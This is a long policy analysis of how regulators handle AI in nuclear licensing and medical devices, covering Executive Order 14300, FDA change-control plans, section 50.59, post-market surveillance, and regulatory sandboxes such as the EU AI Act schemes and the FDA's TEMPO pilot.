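The pressure to save time comes largely from Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), criticises the NRC for guarding against remote risks while ignoring the consequences of doing without nuclear power. According to the order, only two of the reactors the agency has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation.

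The order tells the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on any application to keep an existing one running. The NRC may pause the deadline only if the applicant is at fault. The agency charges applicants by the hour, so the order enforces the deadlines by capping those fees, and the NRC bears the extra cost of a slow review. Unlike the 1938 drug law, the order doesn't automatically approve an application when the deadline passes, and the NRC can still refuse it. But a reviewer who finds a difficult problem in month 17 will be under pressure to accept an incomplete answer.

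The order also calls for staff cuts at the NRC, although it allows the teams that license new reactors to grow. It calls on the agency to reconsider the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk, which the British government has decided to keep. It also directs the government to use "emerging technologies" to speed up the modelling, testing and approval of reactors. The chief executive of Atomic Canyon, an AI company that works with nuclear operators, said in Axios's *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* that the NRC and the industry would need AI to meet the deadlines.

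Two other changes reduce how often someone reviews a design afresh. Under one of them, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, will concentrate on new types of reactor and other significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change, which should free its members from routine work. But a familiar reactor with an unfamiliar AI-based analysis could escape the committee's review unless the NRC counts the method itself as new.

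The order also calls on the NRC not to revisit risks that the Energy or War departments have already addressed. Camacho (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* that critics worried the agency would be unable to double-check those departments' conclusions. NRC staff can observe the departments' reviews, ask questions and submit comments. A former NRC general counsel told Camacho that the agency's own licensing process was "not being displaced". The October rule supports that view, since applicants still have to show that they comply with the NRC's requirements.

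The Energy Department tested Gordian for this same path. A tool that converts the department's safety analysis into an NRC application will carry over any mistake in the analysis, and the NRC now has more reason to rely on the department's earlier approval.

### Whether AI weakens the independent check

In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that the industry has misunderstood what licensing is for. The documents are meant to make the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks. An engineer who has to explain why the emergency pumps will work may notice that all the tests used clean water, but might miss this when given a fluent draft written by AI. AI could therefore make it easier to produce safety cases like the Nimrod's.

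Guerra and Khlaaf also expect language models to make subtle errors that reviewers miss, because people tend to trust automated output. They think careful checking would probably take longer than writing the document without AI. The figures they cite are weak evidence for these claims. In one test, leading models answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions correctly, but those models are now well out of date, and Gordian takes its facts from documents instead of its memory. In an experiment, AI slowed experienced programmers by 19%, but they used tools from early 2025 and were not working on reactors.

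Their case gets better support from a March 2025 review by two NASA researchers, Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, who found no study that measured how automation affects people's ability to supervise the writing of safety arguments. The Energy Department's demonstration didn't measure that effect either.

In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the AI Now Institute calls on the federal government to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting. Supporters of AI drafting reply that people will still make the safety judgements. The director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory told Axios that humans perform the final validation and that AI helps the regulator and the builder find gaps in the analysis. The Energy Department wants experts to spend less time writing and more time reviewing.

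The reply is convincing for work such as reformatting tables or finding missing references, which a ban would also rule out. It is less convincing for the text that explains why a plant is safe. Gordian's confusion between limits and ranges shows that even a seemingly clerical conversion can change the safety case. A sensible rule might let AI draft anything that somebody can check line by line against a source, but require the responsible engineers to write the safety argument themselves.

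The NRC is adopting similar tools. Flanders, in *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, lists generative AI for reviewing licence renewals, increases in power output, and new copies of reactors the agency has already approved. Suppose an applicant's AI checker and the NRC's each miss one error in ten. Of 200 errors, two would get past both checkers if their misses are unrelated, but as many as 20 could if both are built on the same model. Using different models would help, but probably less than it seems, because both may have learned from the same public NRC documents. Atomic Canyon trained its model on over 50 million pages of them, and Gordian can search the agency's document library.

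### Aviation's rule for tools that nobody checks

Aviation has dealt with a version of this problem for decades. DO-178C, the standard for flight software, requires a supplier to qualify a tool if the tool replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is reliable enough for that job. For example, if a program turns an engineer's diagram into flight control code, the supplier can avoid qualifying the program by testing the code as thoroughly as if a person had written it. To skip those tests for the most critical software, the supplier must develop the program to nearly the same standard as the flight software.

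The standard usually sets looser requirements for tools that only check software, because they can miss an error but can't add one. The requirements are stricter if the company uses such a tool's results to justify dropping other checks as well.

Nuclear regulators could apply the same test. An AI that proposes a fuel arrangement wouldn't need qualification if a validated code checks the result, but a surrogate model would need it if its predicted temperatures went directly into the safety case. A drafting tool would be exempt only if an engineer actually checked the draft, which is hard to prove when the draft is 208 pages long and the deadline is close.

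An AI reviewer at the NRC would need qualification as soon as staff stopped reading the sections it had passed. DO-178C's approach doesn't suit a language model well, because it relies on precise requirements for what the tool should do. But the NRC could measure how often the reviewer misses errors by planting mistakes in old applications. As with the liver model, catching all 59 of 59 planted mistakes would support a miss rate below one in 20 for errors of that kind. Swapped safety limits would be a good first test, although the most important errors may be ones nobody thinks to plant.

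## Approving an AI system that will change

Test results apply to one version of a product in one setting. Hip implants and the patients who need them change little after approval, so an implant's test results remain useful for years. An AI product's results can go out of date sooner, because its maker may retrain it every few months, the supplier of the language model it runs on may replace that model, and hospitals may buy new scanners or start treating different patients.

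Deliberate updates are the easiest of these changes to regulate, because someone decides to make them and can test the new version first. Data drift can make a program less accurate without any change to its code. For example, a program that looks for strokes may miss more of them once doctors start using it on patients with milder symptoms. The way people use a program can also drift. Radiologists may come to trust it and only glance at the scans it didn't flag. The program is as accurate as before, but its mistakes do more harm because radiologists are less likely to catch them.

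American quality rules for medical devices deal mainly with deliberate updates. As Lenz points out, they require makers to verify a product again when its design changes, so performance can drift without triggering a new check if the design stays the same. Nuclear operators test pumps and valves on a schedule because equipment wears out even if nobody modifies it. AI products need similar scheduled tests.

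### Approving changes in advance

An American company that significantly changes a cleared device normally has to file a new application. A company that retrained its program every month might have to file twelve a year. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device. The company can then make the changes listed in the plan without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency's final guidance on these plans for AI, covers all three routes to market. Plans are optional, and the guidance isn't binding.

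Suppose the FDA has cleared a program that finds 95% of strokes on scans from two manufacturers' machines. The company wants the program to also read scans from a third manufacturer's machines, which produce grainier images. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the three parts the company's plan for this change would need.

The first part describes the changes, which must be specific, limited and verifiable. "Works with more scanners" would probably be too vague, but the company could list scanners that meet a stated minimum resolution. The company must also state whether updates will be automatic or manual, how often they may happen, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

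The second part is the protocol for making and testing each change. The company would say which hospitals will supply the new scans, which parts of the model it may retrain, and how it will keep the test scans away from the engineers. It would also set the pass mark in advance, for example by requiring 95% confidence that the program finds more than 90% of strokes on the new scanner. In a test with 300 strokes, the program could miss no more than 21. A program that really finds 95% of strokes has about a 95% chance of passing, while one that finds only 90% has slightly less than a 5% chance.

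The company also has to check that the program still works on the two older scanners, since retraining it on grainy images could change its answers for all three. The protocol then covers the release, including what the company will tell users, how it will monitor the new version, and when it would go back to the old one.

The third part is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together. If the new scanner is common in small hospitals without a stroke specialist, someone else is less likely to catch a stroke that the AI misses there. The company would have to explain how it will deal with that risk.

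If the program misses 22 strokes, the company can't release the update under the plan. A good protocol should also limit how many times the company can try again. If the company tested 20 retrained versions that each found only 90% of strokes, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one passed by luck.

The company needs a new application for any change that isn't in the plan, and for most changes to the plan. A company that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally. Every change must stay within the device's intended use. According to the FDA Law Blog, though, the guidance leaves some room to alter the "indications for use", which describe the patients and conditions the device is meant for. In the FDA's examples, a company could use a plan to make a skin-lesion tool work with more smartphones, but not to add heat imaging or to offer the tool directly to patients.

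### How nuclear plants decide which changes need approval

American nuclear operators can make many changes that nobody listed in advance. The rule is section 50.59, and eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* gives its text. An operator can change the plant or its procedures without a licence amendment if the technical specifications in the licence stay the same and the change does none of the following:

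1. makes an accident covered by the safety analysis more than minimally more frequent
2. makes a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely
3. makes the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse
4. makes the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse
5. creates the possibility of a new type of accident
6. creates the possibility of a malfunction with a new result
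7. exceeds or alters a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the fuel cladding
8. departs from the calculation methods used in the safety analysis

The operator must record why none of these applies and send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every 24 months.

Suppose an operator wants to replace a conventional cooling-water controller with a neural network. The old controller usually fails by sticking in one position, and the safety analysis covers that. The network might instead fail by opening and closing the valves rapidly, which nobody has analysed. If the controller is important to safety, the sixth criterion would require the operator to get approval first, even if the network failed less often than the old controller.

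A PCCP allows only changes that the regulator has reviewed in advance, while section 50.59 allows unforeseen changes if their effects on safety are minimal. Section 50.59 works for a pump because engineers can compare the new pump with a detailed safety analysis of the old one. They can't predict the effects of retraining a network in the same way, and testing for small effects takes too long. If "minimal" meant an increase of no more than 10% in the failure rate, and a system failed once in 10,000 demands before the change, testers would need more than six million demands for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase. Approving a list of changes in advance therefore seems better suited to AI.

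Device regulators could still borrow the fifth and sixth criteria. For example, a test that counts missed strokes won't reveal that an updated program has begun to mark the wrong side of the brain. A plan should require the maker to check for new kinds of error as well as an increase in known ones.

The NRC's pending proposal to relax prior review of calculation methods would make section 50.59 more like a PCCP. The NRC would first have to approve the operator's programme for checking each method, and each new version of the method would have to meet the programme's criteria. The agency would judge how an operator decides to trust a model instead of examining each new model. The NRC cites FDA guidance on the credibility of simulations as the most prominent example of this approach. But FDA reviewers still see the evidence for the simulations in each device application, so the guidance is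 only a partial precedent. A PCCP is a closer match, though it must also list the planned changes.

The same proposal would let operators use a probabilistic risk assessment to show that a change meets the first two criteria. This probably wouldn't help much with AI, because the assessment would need a failure probability for the AI component, and for many models nobody can estimate one.

### Whether small changes can add up

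Small losses can add up over a series of updates, as they can along a chain of 510(k) predicates. If a plan let the share of strokes a program detects fall by up to one percentage point with each version, ten updates could lower it from 95% to 85% without a failed test. Requiring the company to compare every version with the one the FDA cleared would limit the total permitted loss to one point.

Regulators seem to favour the second approach. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national agencies, wants an updated device to keep meeting the performance requirements of the authorised version, according to its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). Similarly, the FDA requires makers who use a device with a PCCP as their predicate to compare their own device with the version that existed before the planned changes. An updated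 version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application, so the baseline changes only after a regulator has reviewed the device again.

Even with a fixed baseline, combinations of changes can go untested. If a company adds a new scanner, then lower-dose scans, then older patients, and tests each change separately, it may never test the program on a low-dose scan of an 85-year-old from the new scanner. With ten such changes, there are 1,024 possible combinations. IMDRF asks makers to describe the cumulative impact of all the changes "where possible", so a maker could omit this by saying it wasn't possible. IMDRF also suggests limiting the number of changes in a plan, mainly so that regulators can review it properly. A limit would also reduce the number of possible combinations, if the maker had to apply again after making all the changes in the plan.

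### Who decides how much worse is too much

The maker proposes the pass mark, and the FDA decides whether to accept it. IMDRF says such criteria should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. These requirements are sensible, but they don't specify whether a fall from 95% to 93% matters.

If 10,000 stroke patients a year have their scans read by the program, that fall means 200 more missed strokes. Few of those patients will be harmed if a radiologist reads every scan within minutes anyway, but many more could be if the program decides which scans the only radiologist on duty reads first. The right threshold depends on what happens after a mistake, and hospitals know more about that than the maker does. The maker also has a reason to prefer a loose threshold, because crossing it may mean withdrawing the product. Regulators should probably set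 the threshold for high-risk devices themselves, with advice from clinicians who use them.

An average can also hide a serious problem. If a tenth of the stroke patients are scanned on the new scanner and the program finds only 80% of their strokes, its overall figure falls from 95% to just 93.5%. So each scanner and each large group of patients needs its own threshold.

### Models that the device maker doesn't control

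A company that builds an insulin app on another firm's language model can't list that firm's changes in a plan, because it doesn't know what they will be. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that such a model may determine what the app refuses to discuss, how it formats its answers and which version is running, while the device maker may have little access to information about the model. An update meant to make the model more cautious might stop it from advising a patient who has taken a double dose of insulin. A small change in how the model writes numbers could be worse if the app's code has to read them.

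The device maker can test the whole app thoroughly without seeing the model's training data, so it can still give good evidence about a version that stays fixed, but not about one that the supplier may replace at any time. It should have a contract that keeps the tested version running, or run a copy of the model on its own computers. Either arrangement is temporary, because suppliers retire old versions and old software develops security problems. When it changes models, the maker would have to repeat its tests and possibly file a new application.

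In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA suggested that model suppliers could voluntarily give some of the missing information directly to the agency in confidential files, called foundation model device master files. With the supplier's permission, a device maker could refer to a file in its application instead of reproducing information it may not have, and the FDA could use the same file for many devices. According to Covington, the file might contain model cards, which are short documents about a model's training and limits. Innolitics says it might also include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and commitments about updates.

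The commitments about updates may be the most useful part. If a supplier promised six months' notice before retiring a version, device makers would have time to test its replacement. Information about training data would also help, because only the supplier can tell the FDA whether that data included the questions in a medical benchmark. If one maker found a dangerous flaw in a model, the files could help the agency work out which other devices shared it.

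However, lodging a file wouldn't mean that the FDA had authorised the model, and device makers would still have to show that their own products were safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The scheme would also be voluntary, and a supplier with millions of other customers may not want to disclose its training data or promise to keep old versions running for a few medical companies.

### What monitoring can detect

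Post-market surveillance is the maker's duty to watch how a product performs once people are using it. WSGR describes three methods the FDA is considering for generative AI, each of which misses a different kind of problem.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes to the model | A replacement model that performs worse | Changes in patients, because the test cases stay the same |
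| Having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs | Wrong answers in actual use | Rare errors |
| Watching for drift in the patients, the data or the model | New scanners, different patients | Wrong answers to inputs that look normal |

The second blind spot is large. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous and clinicians review 200 answers a month, they have only about an 18% chance of seeing a dangerous one in any month. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* suggests combining automatic drift alerts with periodic reviews by radiologists, which would cover some of the gaps. It also notes that makers increasingly depend on hospitals for data, which raises questions about patients' consent and privacy.

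None of the three methods directly measures whether doctors have stopped checking the software. A hospital could record how often doctors overrule it, but a decline might mean either that the software has improved or that nobody is reading its output carefully. Occasionally inserting old scans with known mistakes would help the hospital tell which, provided it kept those scans out of patients' records.

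Surveillance finds faults only after patients have been exposed to them, and IMDRF acknowledges that PCCPs can "redistribute risks across the lifecycle". The harm depends on how quickly somebody notices the fault. Suppose a hospital treats 200 stroke patients a year, and its program normally misses 10 of them but then deteriorates and begins to miss 20. If the hospital investigates whenever it counts 16 or more missed strokes in a year, it has about an 86% chance of noticing the change within the first year. By then, the program will have missed strokes in about ten extra patients.

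If 50 such hospitals each monitored the program alone, it would miss strokes in about 500 extra patients in that year. If they pooled their results, they would see 200 stroke patients in about a week and could detect the problem after about ten extra misses across all 50 hospitals. This assumes that they learn about missed strokes promptly, which is optimistic, but it shows how much pooling could reduce the harm. A maker that wants approval on weaker evidence should at least have to arrange this pooling.

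Delaying a good update also harms patients. If a new version finds 97% of strokes instead of 95%, a six-month delay means 100 more missed strokes at a rate of 10,000 stroke patients a year. The maker can reduce both harms by first running the new version silently beside the old one, then releasing it to a few hospitals and restoring the old version if the new one does worse. With these safeguards, regulators can reasonably accept somewhat weaker evidence before approval when mistakes show up quickly and doctors can correct them. Weaker evidence is much harder to justify for an app that adjusts insulin doses at home, where a patient may act on a wrong instruction within minutes.

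## What a regulatory sandbox is and what it relaxes

Monitoring a product can't produce evidence until people use it, and often they can't use it until a regulator has approved it. Some regulatory sandboxes let a limited group use the product under supervision before it is approved. Others relax no rules, so anyone judging a sandbox has to check which rules still apply inside it.

In any sandbox, a regulator admits selected developers for a limited time, agrees with each developer on what the developer will try, and follows the results. The regulator also hopes to learn whether its own rules suit the product. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, defines a sandbox more narrowly, as a supervised space where companies test products in real-world conditions before selling them. That definition would exclude schemes in which regulators and developers only work through a hypothetical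 case together.

| Arrangement | What it provides | How a sandbox differs |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | Evidence of what a product does to patients | May include a trial, but also examines whether the rules fit |
| Pilot | A small first run of a product or policy | Always involves a regulator |
| Waiver | Exemption from a rule | Involves supervision, and often exempts nobody from anything |
| Regulator's advice | Answers about how existing rules apply | The regulator also sees the product tried out, or works through a case in detail |

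These arrangements overlap. The FDA calls its TEMPO scheme a pilot, but TEMPO is also a sandbox, and it relies on enforcement discretion, which is close to a waiver. Under enforcement discretion, a regulator chooses not to enforce a rule that still applies. The regulator can therefore later decide to enforce it, and an injured patient may still be able to sue.

### Where the idea came from

The term "regulatory sandbox" comes from financial regulation. In 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened a sandbox in which firms could try new services on a small number of real customers. The FCA could give a firm a restricted licence for the test, waive some of its own rules, or promise not to take enforcement action. It couldn't waive acts of Parliament, and each firm had to agree on safeguards for its customers. In the first two rounds, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and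 41 ran tests.

The best study of the scheme is by Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, first published through the Bank for International Settlements in 2020. They compared firms that had entered the sandbox with others, including firms that entered in later rounds. Because the FCA had also picked the later entrants, comparing the two groups helps to separate the effect of the sandbox from the FCA's skill at picking promising firms. Entering the sandbox increased the capital a firm raised by about 15% and its chance of raising any by about half. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive and to patent something.

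None of this shows that their products were safe. The study didn't measure whether customers lost money, and investors may favour a firm that has a regulator's attention even if its product is no better. A bank can also refund a customer after a failed test, but a refund wouldn't undo the harm to a patient whose stroke the software missed.

### The EU's supervised testing

Some sandboxes leave every rule in place and exist only so that the regulator and the participants can learn. Britain's nuclear and medical device sandboxes are mainly of this kind. Article 57 of the EU's AI Act goes a little further by giving participants some protection from fines. It also requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, either its own or one it shares with other states.

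Suppose a start-up applies to join a sandbox with a program that reads brain scans. Under Article 58 of the EU AI Act, the national authority must decide within three months and can't charge a small company for taking part, except to recover exceptional costs. The two sides then agree on a sandbox plan that sets out the objectives, methods, conditions and timetable. If the start-up wants to test the program in a hospital, they must also agree on safeguards for patients' health, safety and rights.

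At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the start-up did, the results and the lessons learned. The start-up can show this report to the notified body that certifies its device, and the body must consider it favourably. The report may therefore speed up certification but can't replace it.

If the start-up follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it can't be fined for breaking the AI Act during the test. Fines for breaching the Act's high-risk duties can otherwise reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. This protection extends to other laws only if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the test and gave guidance. The start-up remains liable for any harm it causes others, and the authority can stop the test if it finds a serious risk that can't be reduced. EU device law still applies, including its rules for studies on patients.

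The start-up also still needs a lawful reason to use patients' data. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, asked the European Commission to make this explicit. It also suggested creating sandboxes for particular technologies as well as for particular industries. If a language model invents facts, regulators running a sandbox for medicine and one for law might each treat this as a problem in their own field and miss the common cause.

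Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes. Amendments to the Act in July moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley. The Act's duties for AI medical devices start a year later. If a state opens its sandbox on the deadline and takes three months to accept a device maker, the maker will have only nine months to test its product and fix any problems before the duties apply. The amendments also created a sandbox run by the EU's AI Office, which the Commission had proposed to open in 2028, according to the law firm CMS.

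The Commission must also adopt an implementing regulation with detailed rules for the sandboxes. Its consultation on a draft closed on 30 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* (2025), but it had not adopted the rules when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) appeared in April. The July amendments then required the rules to also cover governance, including the role of data protection authorities, so the Commission may have had to revise its draft.

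The draft would have authorities consider whether an applicant's project is economically viable. The EDPS objected that authorities might be unable to judge this and that the Act doesn't mention it. The criterion also seems to put the kind of success that Cornelli and colleagues measured ahead of safety.

The European Parliamentary Research Service warned that some national authorities will have more resources than others and that developers may choose the least demanding sandbox. Article 58 increases the incentive to do so, because participation in any country's sandbox must have the same legal effect throughout the EU. A notified body could read a lenient authority's exit report sceptically, but manufacturers pay notified bodies and can choose among them.

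Commentators also disagree about how so much experimentation affects the law. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues that the AI Act makes the rules less stable by allowing perpetual experimentation. Divissenko is more hopeful about a separate, non-binding proposal on sandboxes that the Commission published in September 2026, and sees it as a way to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Sandboxes can simplify regulation only if regulators change the rules that tests show don't work, and neither Article 57 nor Article 58 requires them to.

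### American schemes that suspend rules

American lawmakers have been more willing to suspend rules. The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies ask the White House's science office to have federal regulations waived or modified for them. Each waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. If the agency responsible for a regulation didn't respond within 90 days, the office would presume that the agency had no objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the office, which could overrule the agency.

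A ten-year exemption is hard to call a test. The presumption of consent also resembles the default approval that Congress removed from drug law in 1962.

Under a 2024 law, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign an agreement with a company to relax particular state requirements for a year, with one possible extension. Texas has since created a similar programme that lasts up to 36 months.

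In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with the company Doctronic, whose AI would renew prescriptions without a doctor's involvement. The agreement covers about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and excludes riskier ones such as painkillers and injections. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the software handled that class alone.

If the doctors found no dangerous mistakes in 250 renewals, the 3/p rule would support a claim that fewer than 1 in 83 is dangerous, so as many as 120 of the next 10,000 could still be. Renewing a drug is safer than prescribing a new one, because a doctor has already chosen it and the patient has usually tolerated it. Delays also cause harm, since patients who can't get an appointment may run out of blood pressure pills. But 250 renewals are too few to rule out mistakes that would be unacceptable across 10,000, such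 as missing a new kidney problem that makes the usual dose toxic.

Utah can suspend only its own rules, such as those on who may prescribe, so it can't exempt a product from federal device law. ATA Action, a lobby group for telemedicine companies, has asked the FDA for joint federal and state sandboxes (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). A joint scheme would remove the conflict between federal and state rules, but also the protection that one set gives when the other is too lax.

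### TEMPO, which allows use before approval

The FDA announced TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) in December 2025 alongside ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare experiment that began in July 2026. ACCESS pays healthcare organisations for managing chronic conditions and ties the payments to measurable improvements in patients' health. TEMPO lets selected makers offer ACCESS patients devices for managing these conditions without the FDA authorisation normally required.

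The FDA set out the terms in FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025). Doctors must supervise the treatment, and the device must not present a potential for serious risk. It must also be for patients with conditions in one of four groups:

- high blood pressure, abnormal cholesterol, prediabetes, or excess weight
- diabetes, chronic kidney disease, or disease caused by clogged arteries
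- chronic muscle or joint pain
- depression or anxiety

The FDA expects to accept up to about ten makers in each group, or 40 in all. Makers must be based in the United States, but a foreign company can qualify through an American entity that has a US tax number and keeps its device records at a registered American site, according to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. The device should also be finished or nearly finished, because the scheme is for products that doctors could already use in treatment.

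A maker can ask the FDA not to enforce several rules, mainly the requirement for premarket authorisation, but also the rules on studies of unauthorised devices, informed consent, and ethics board review. The FDA may relax some quality rules too, although it generally expects participants to have a compliant quality system. It decides case by case which requests to grant.

Informed consent became compulsory in American drug trials after the thalidomide case. Patients in TEMPO keep some of this protection. Medicare requires "enhanced consent", under which patients must be told that the device is in an FDA pilot and that the agency will receive some of their data, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*. A patient could agree without realising that the FDA has not yet evaluated whether the device works for this use. In a normal study, the researchers would also have to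 explain the foreseeable risks and the alternatives.

In return, the FDA expects makers to collect data on how patients do, share the data during the pilot, and eventually apply for authorisation. Before accepting a maker, it may ask for evidence that the device is adequately safe and a "reasonable expectation" that it could help. It may also ask for a plan to reduce risks, performance goals, a statistical analysis plan, a date for the application, and reports on harm and progress, for example every six months. It offers rounds of talks, of perhaps 45 days, to settle specific questions about the application, but it doesn't promise to approve the device.

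By 21 August 2026 the FDA had accepted four companies, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*.

| Company | What the device does | How it could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Combines glucose readings with AI advice, and helps to screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes | False reassurance delays a diagnosis |
| Cadence | Helps doctors and specialist nurses adjust drugs for stage 2 high blood pressure | Too high a dose makes an elderly patient faint |
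| Limbic | Delivers talking therapy for depression or anxiety through an AI voice agent | The agent misses signs that a patient is suicidal |
| SonderMind | Offers an app for depression or anxiety alongside therapy or drugs | A patient relies on the app when they need urgent care |

It is hard to see how all four meet the requirement of no potential for serious risk. When it launched TEMPO, the FDA gave prediabetes, back strain and depression as examples of suitable conditions. Stage 2 high blood pressure is more serious than prediabetes, and depression can be fatal. SonderMind's app isn't meant for people who are suicidal or have psychosis, according to MedTech Dive, but a patient may become suicidal after starting to use it, and the risk is low only if the supervising clinician notices in time.

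Limbic's therapy sessions are 20-minute phone calls with the AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. If one clinician oversees 300 patients who each have a weekly call, the calls total 100 hours a week. The clinician couldn't listen to them all and would depend on software to pick out the worrying ones. A fault in that software could undermine the supervision that is supposed to make the device safe.

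The amount of earlier evidence also varies. Limbic has seven peer-reviewed papers, while the other three companies have published little about the studies behind their products, according to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes*. The FDA may have seen unpublished evidence, so outsiders can't tell how much was enough to get a device into the scheme.

In *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025), Morgan Lewis complained of "scant details" and compared TEMPO with Pre-Cert, an earlier FDA pilot. In Pre-Cert, the agency explored whether it could review software less closely if it had already examined the company that made it. It concluded in 2022 that it would need new powers from Congress. The FDA reached this useful finding without suspending the approval rule for anyone.

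### The precedent of accelerated drug approval

Since 1992, the FDA has let companies sell some drugs before the evidence is complete. Under accelerated approval, a drug for a serious disease can go on sale because it improves a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then usually has to run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better. The scheme began during the AIDS epidemic and helped patients get effective HIV drugs sooner.

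Many of the confirmatory trials have been late. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general examined all 278 accelerated approvals since the program began and found that 104 still had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of these, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, in a few cases by more than five years. Some finished trials also had disappointing results. In 2024 Ian Liu and colleagues studied 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, trials had confirmed a benefit to patients for only 43%, although the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval.

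It can also take years to remove a drug that fails. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births. Results from a larger trial showed in 2019 that it didn't work, but the company contested the FDA's proposal to withdraw it, and the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

Companies have a financial reason to delay confirmatory trials. Suppose a drug earns $400 million a year and has a 30% chance of failing its trial. Each year of delay is worth an average of $120 million to the company, because a drug that would have failed stays on sale. If the trial succeeds, finishing early brings in little extra money, since the drug is already on sale. In December 2022 Congress responded by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. It also required progress reports every six months and made withdrawal faster.

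A company in TEMPO has a better reason to finish, because it can't offer the device for the same purpose outside ACCESS until the FDA authorises it. But the market inside ACCESS could be large. Fierce Healthcare said Limbic might reach 34 million Medicare beneficiaries, though only those with depression or anxiety who join the scheme would be eligible. The FDA can also end its enforcement discretion more easily than it can withdraw an approval.

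TEMPO is weaker than accelerated approval in other ways. A drug needs good trial evidence that it affects the surrogate, while a TEMPO device needs only a reasonable expectation of benefit. Hogan Lovells also points out that the founding notice sets no limit on how long a device may stay in the pilot and doesn't specify what happens if the data are negative or inconclusive. Accelerated approval ran into trouble over both issues.

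### New evidence or a lower standard?

Supporters of TEMPO say it solves a chicken-and-egg problem. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* says companies struggle to get authorisation without data from real use, while hospitals and insurers hesitate to use a product that lacks such data. Ross Harper, Limbic's chief executive, says the existing rules were written before generative AI.

The first argument is only partly right. A company can already test an unauthorised device on patients in a clinical study, with informed consent and ethics review. Limbic doesn't need TEMPO to find out whether its therapy relieves depression. A randomised trial would answer that question better, because a company that follows only its own patients can't tell how many would have improved without treatment. If 40% would have improved without treatment and 50% improve with the AI, a randomised trial with about 390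 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Wider use can reveal problems that a trial of that size could miss. If the AI's advice seriously harms 1 patient in 5,000, the chance that at least one patient is affected is about 8% among 390 patients and 95% among 15,000. Wider use can also reveal whether clinicians stop reading the AI's reports after six uneventful months, or whether patients who are hard of hearing give up on the calls. A trial might miss both, because its staff check more carefully and it may enrol fewer patients with hearing loss.

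TEMPO could produce both kinds of evidence. If a clinic can't start every patient at once, it could choose by lottery which patients get the AI now and which get three months of ordinary care first. Comparing the two groups would show whether the AI works, and continuing to follow everyone would help reveal rare harm. This would count as research, so the FDA should keep the rules on informed consent and ethics review. The extra paperwork would be small compared with the value of a proper comparison group.

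Whether a sandbox lowers the standard of proof depends mainly on who can use the product before the evidence is complete. The EU's sandboxes don't lower it, as long as notified bodies treat an exit report as evidence rather than a certificate. Utah's scheme lowers it, because the software can renew prescriptions on its own after a check that would miss many dangerous faults. TEMPO keeps the same standard for eventual authorisation but lowers it for patients who use the device in the meantime. The Next Web's *The FDA just picked its first company to sell an unauthorised device* described this arrangement as skipping authorisation in exchange for data.

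Temporarily lowering the standard can still be justified, especially when wider use will answer a question that a trial can't, mistakes are easy to notice and reverse, and patients know that nobody has yet shown that the product works. Dexcom's program comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because a laboratory test can check its screening results. The case for Limbic's is weaker, because a missed suicide risk can't be reversed and a clinician may have no other sign of it.

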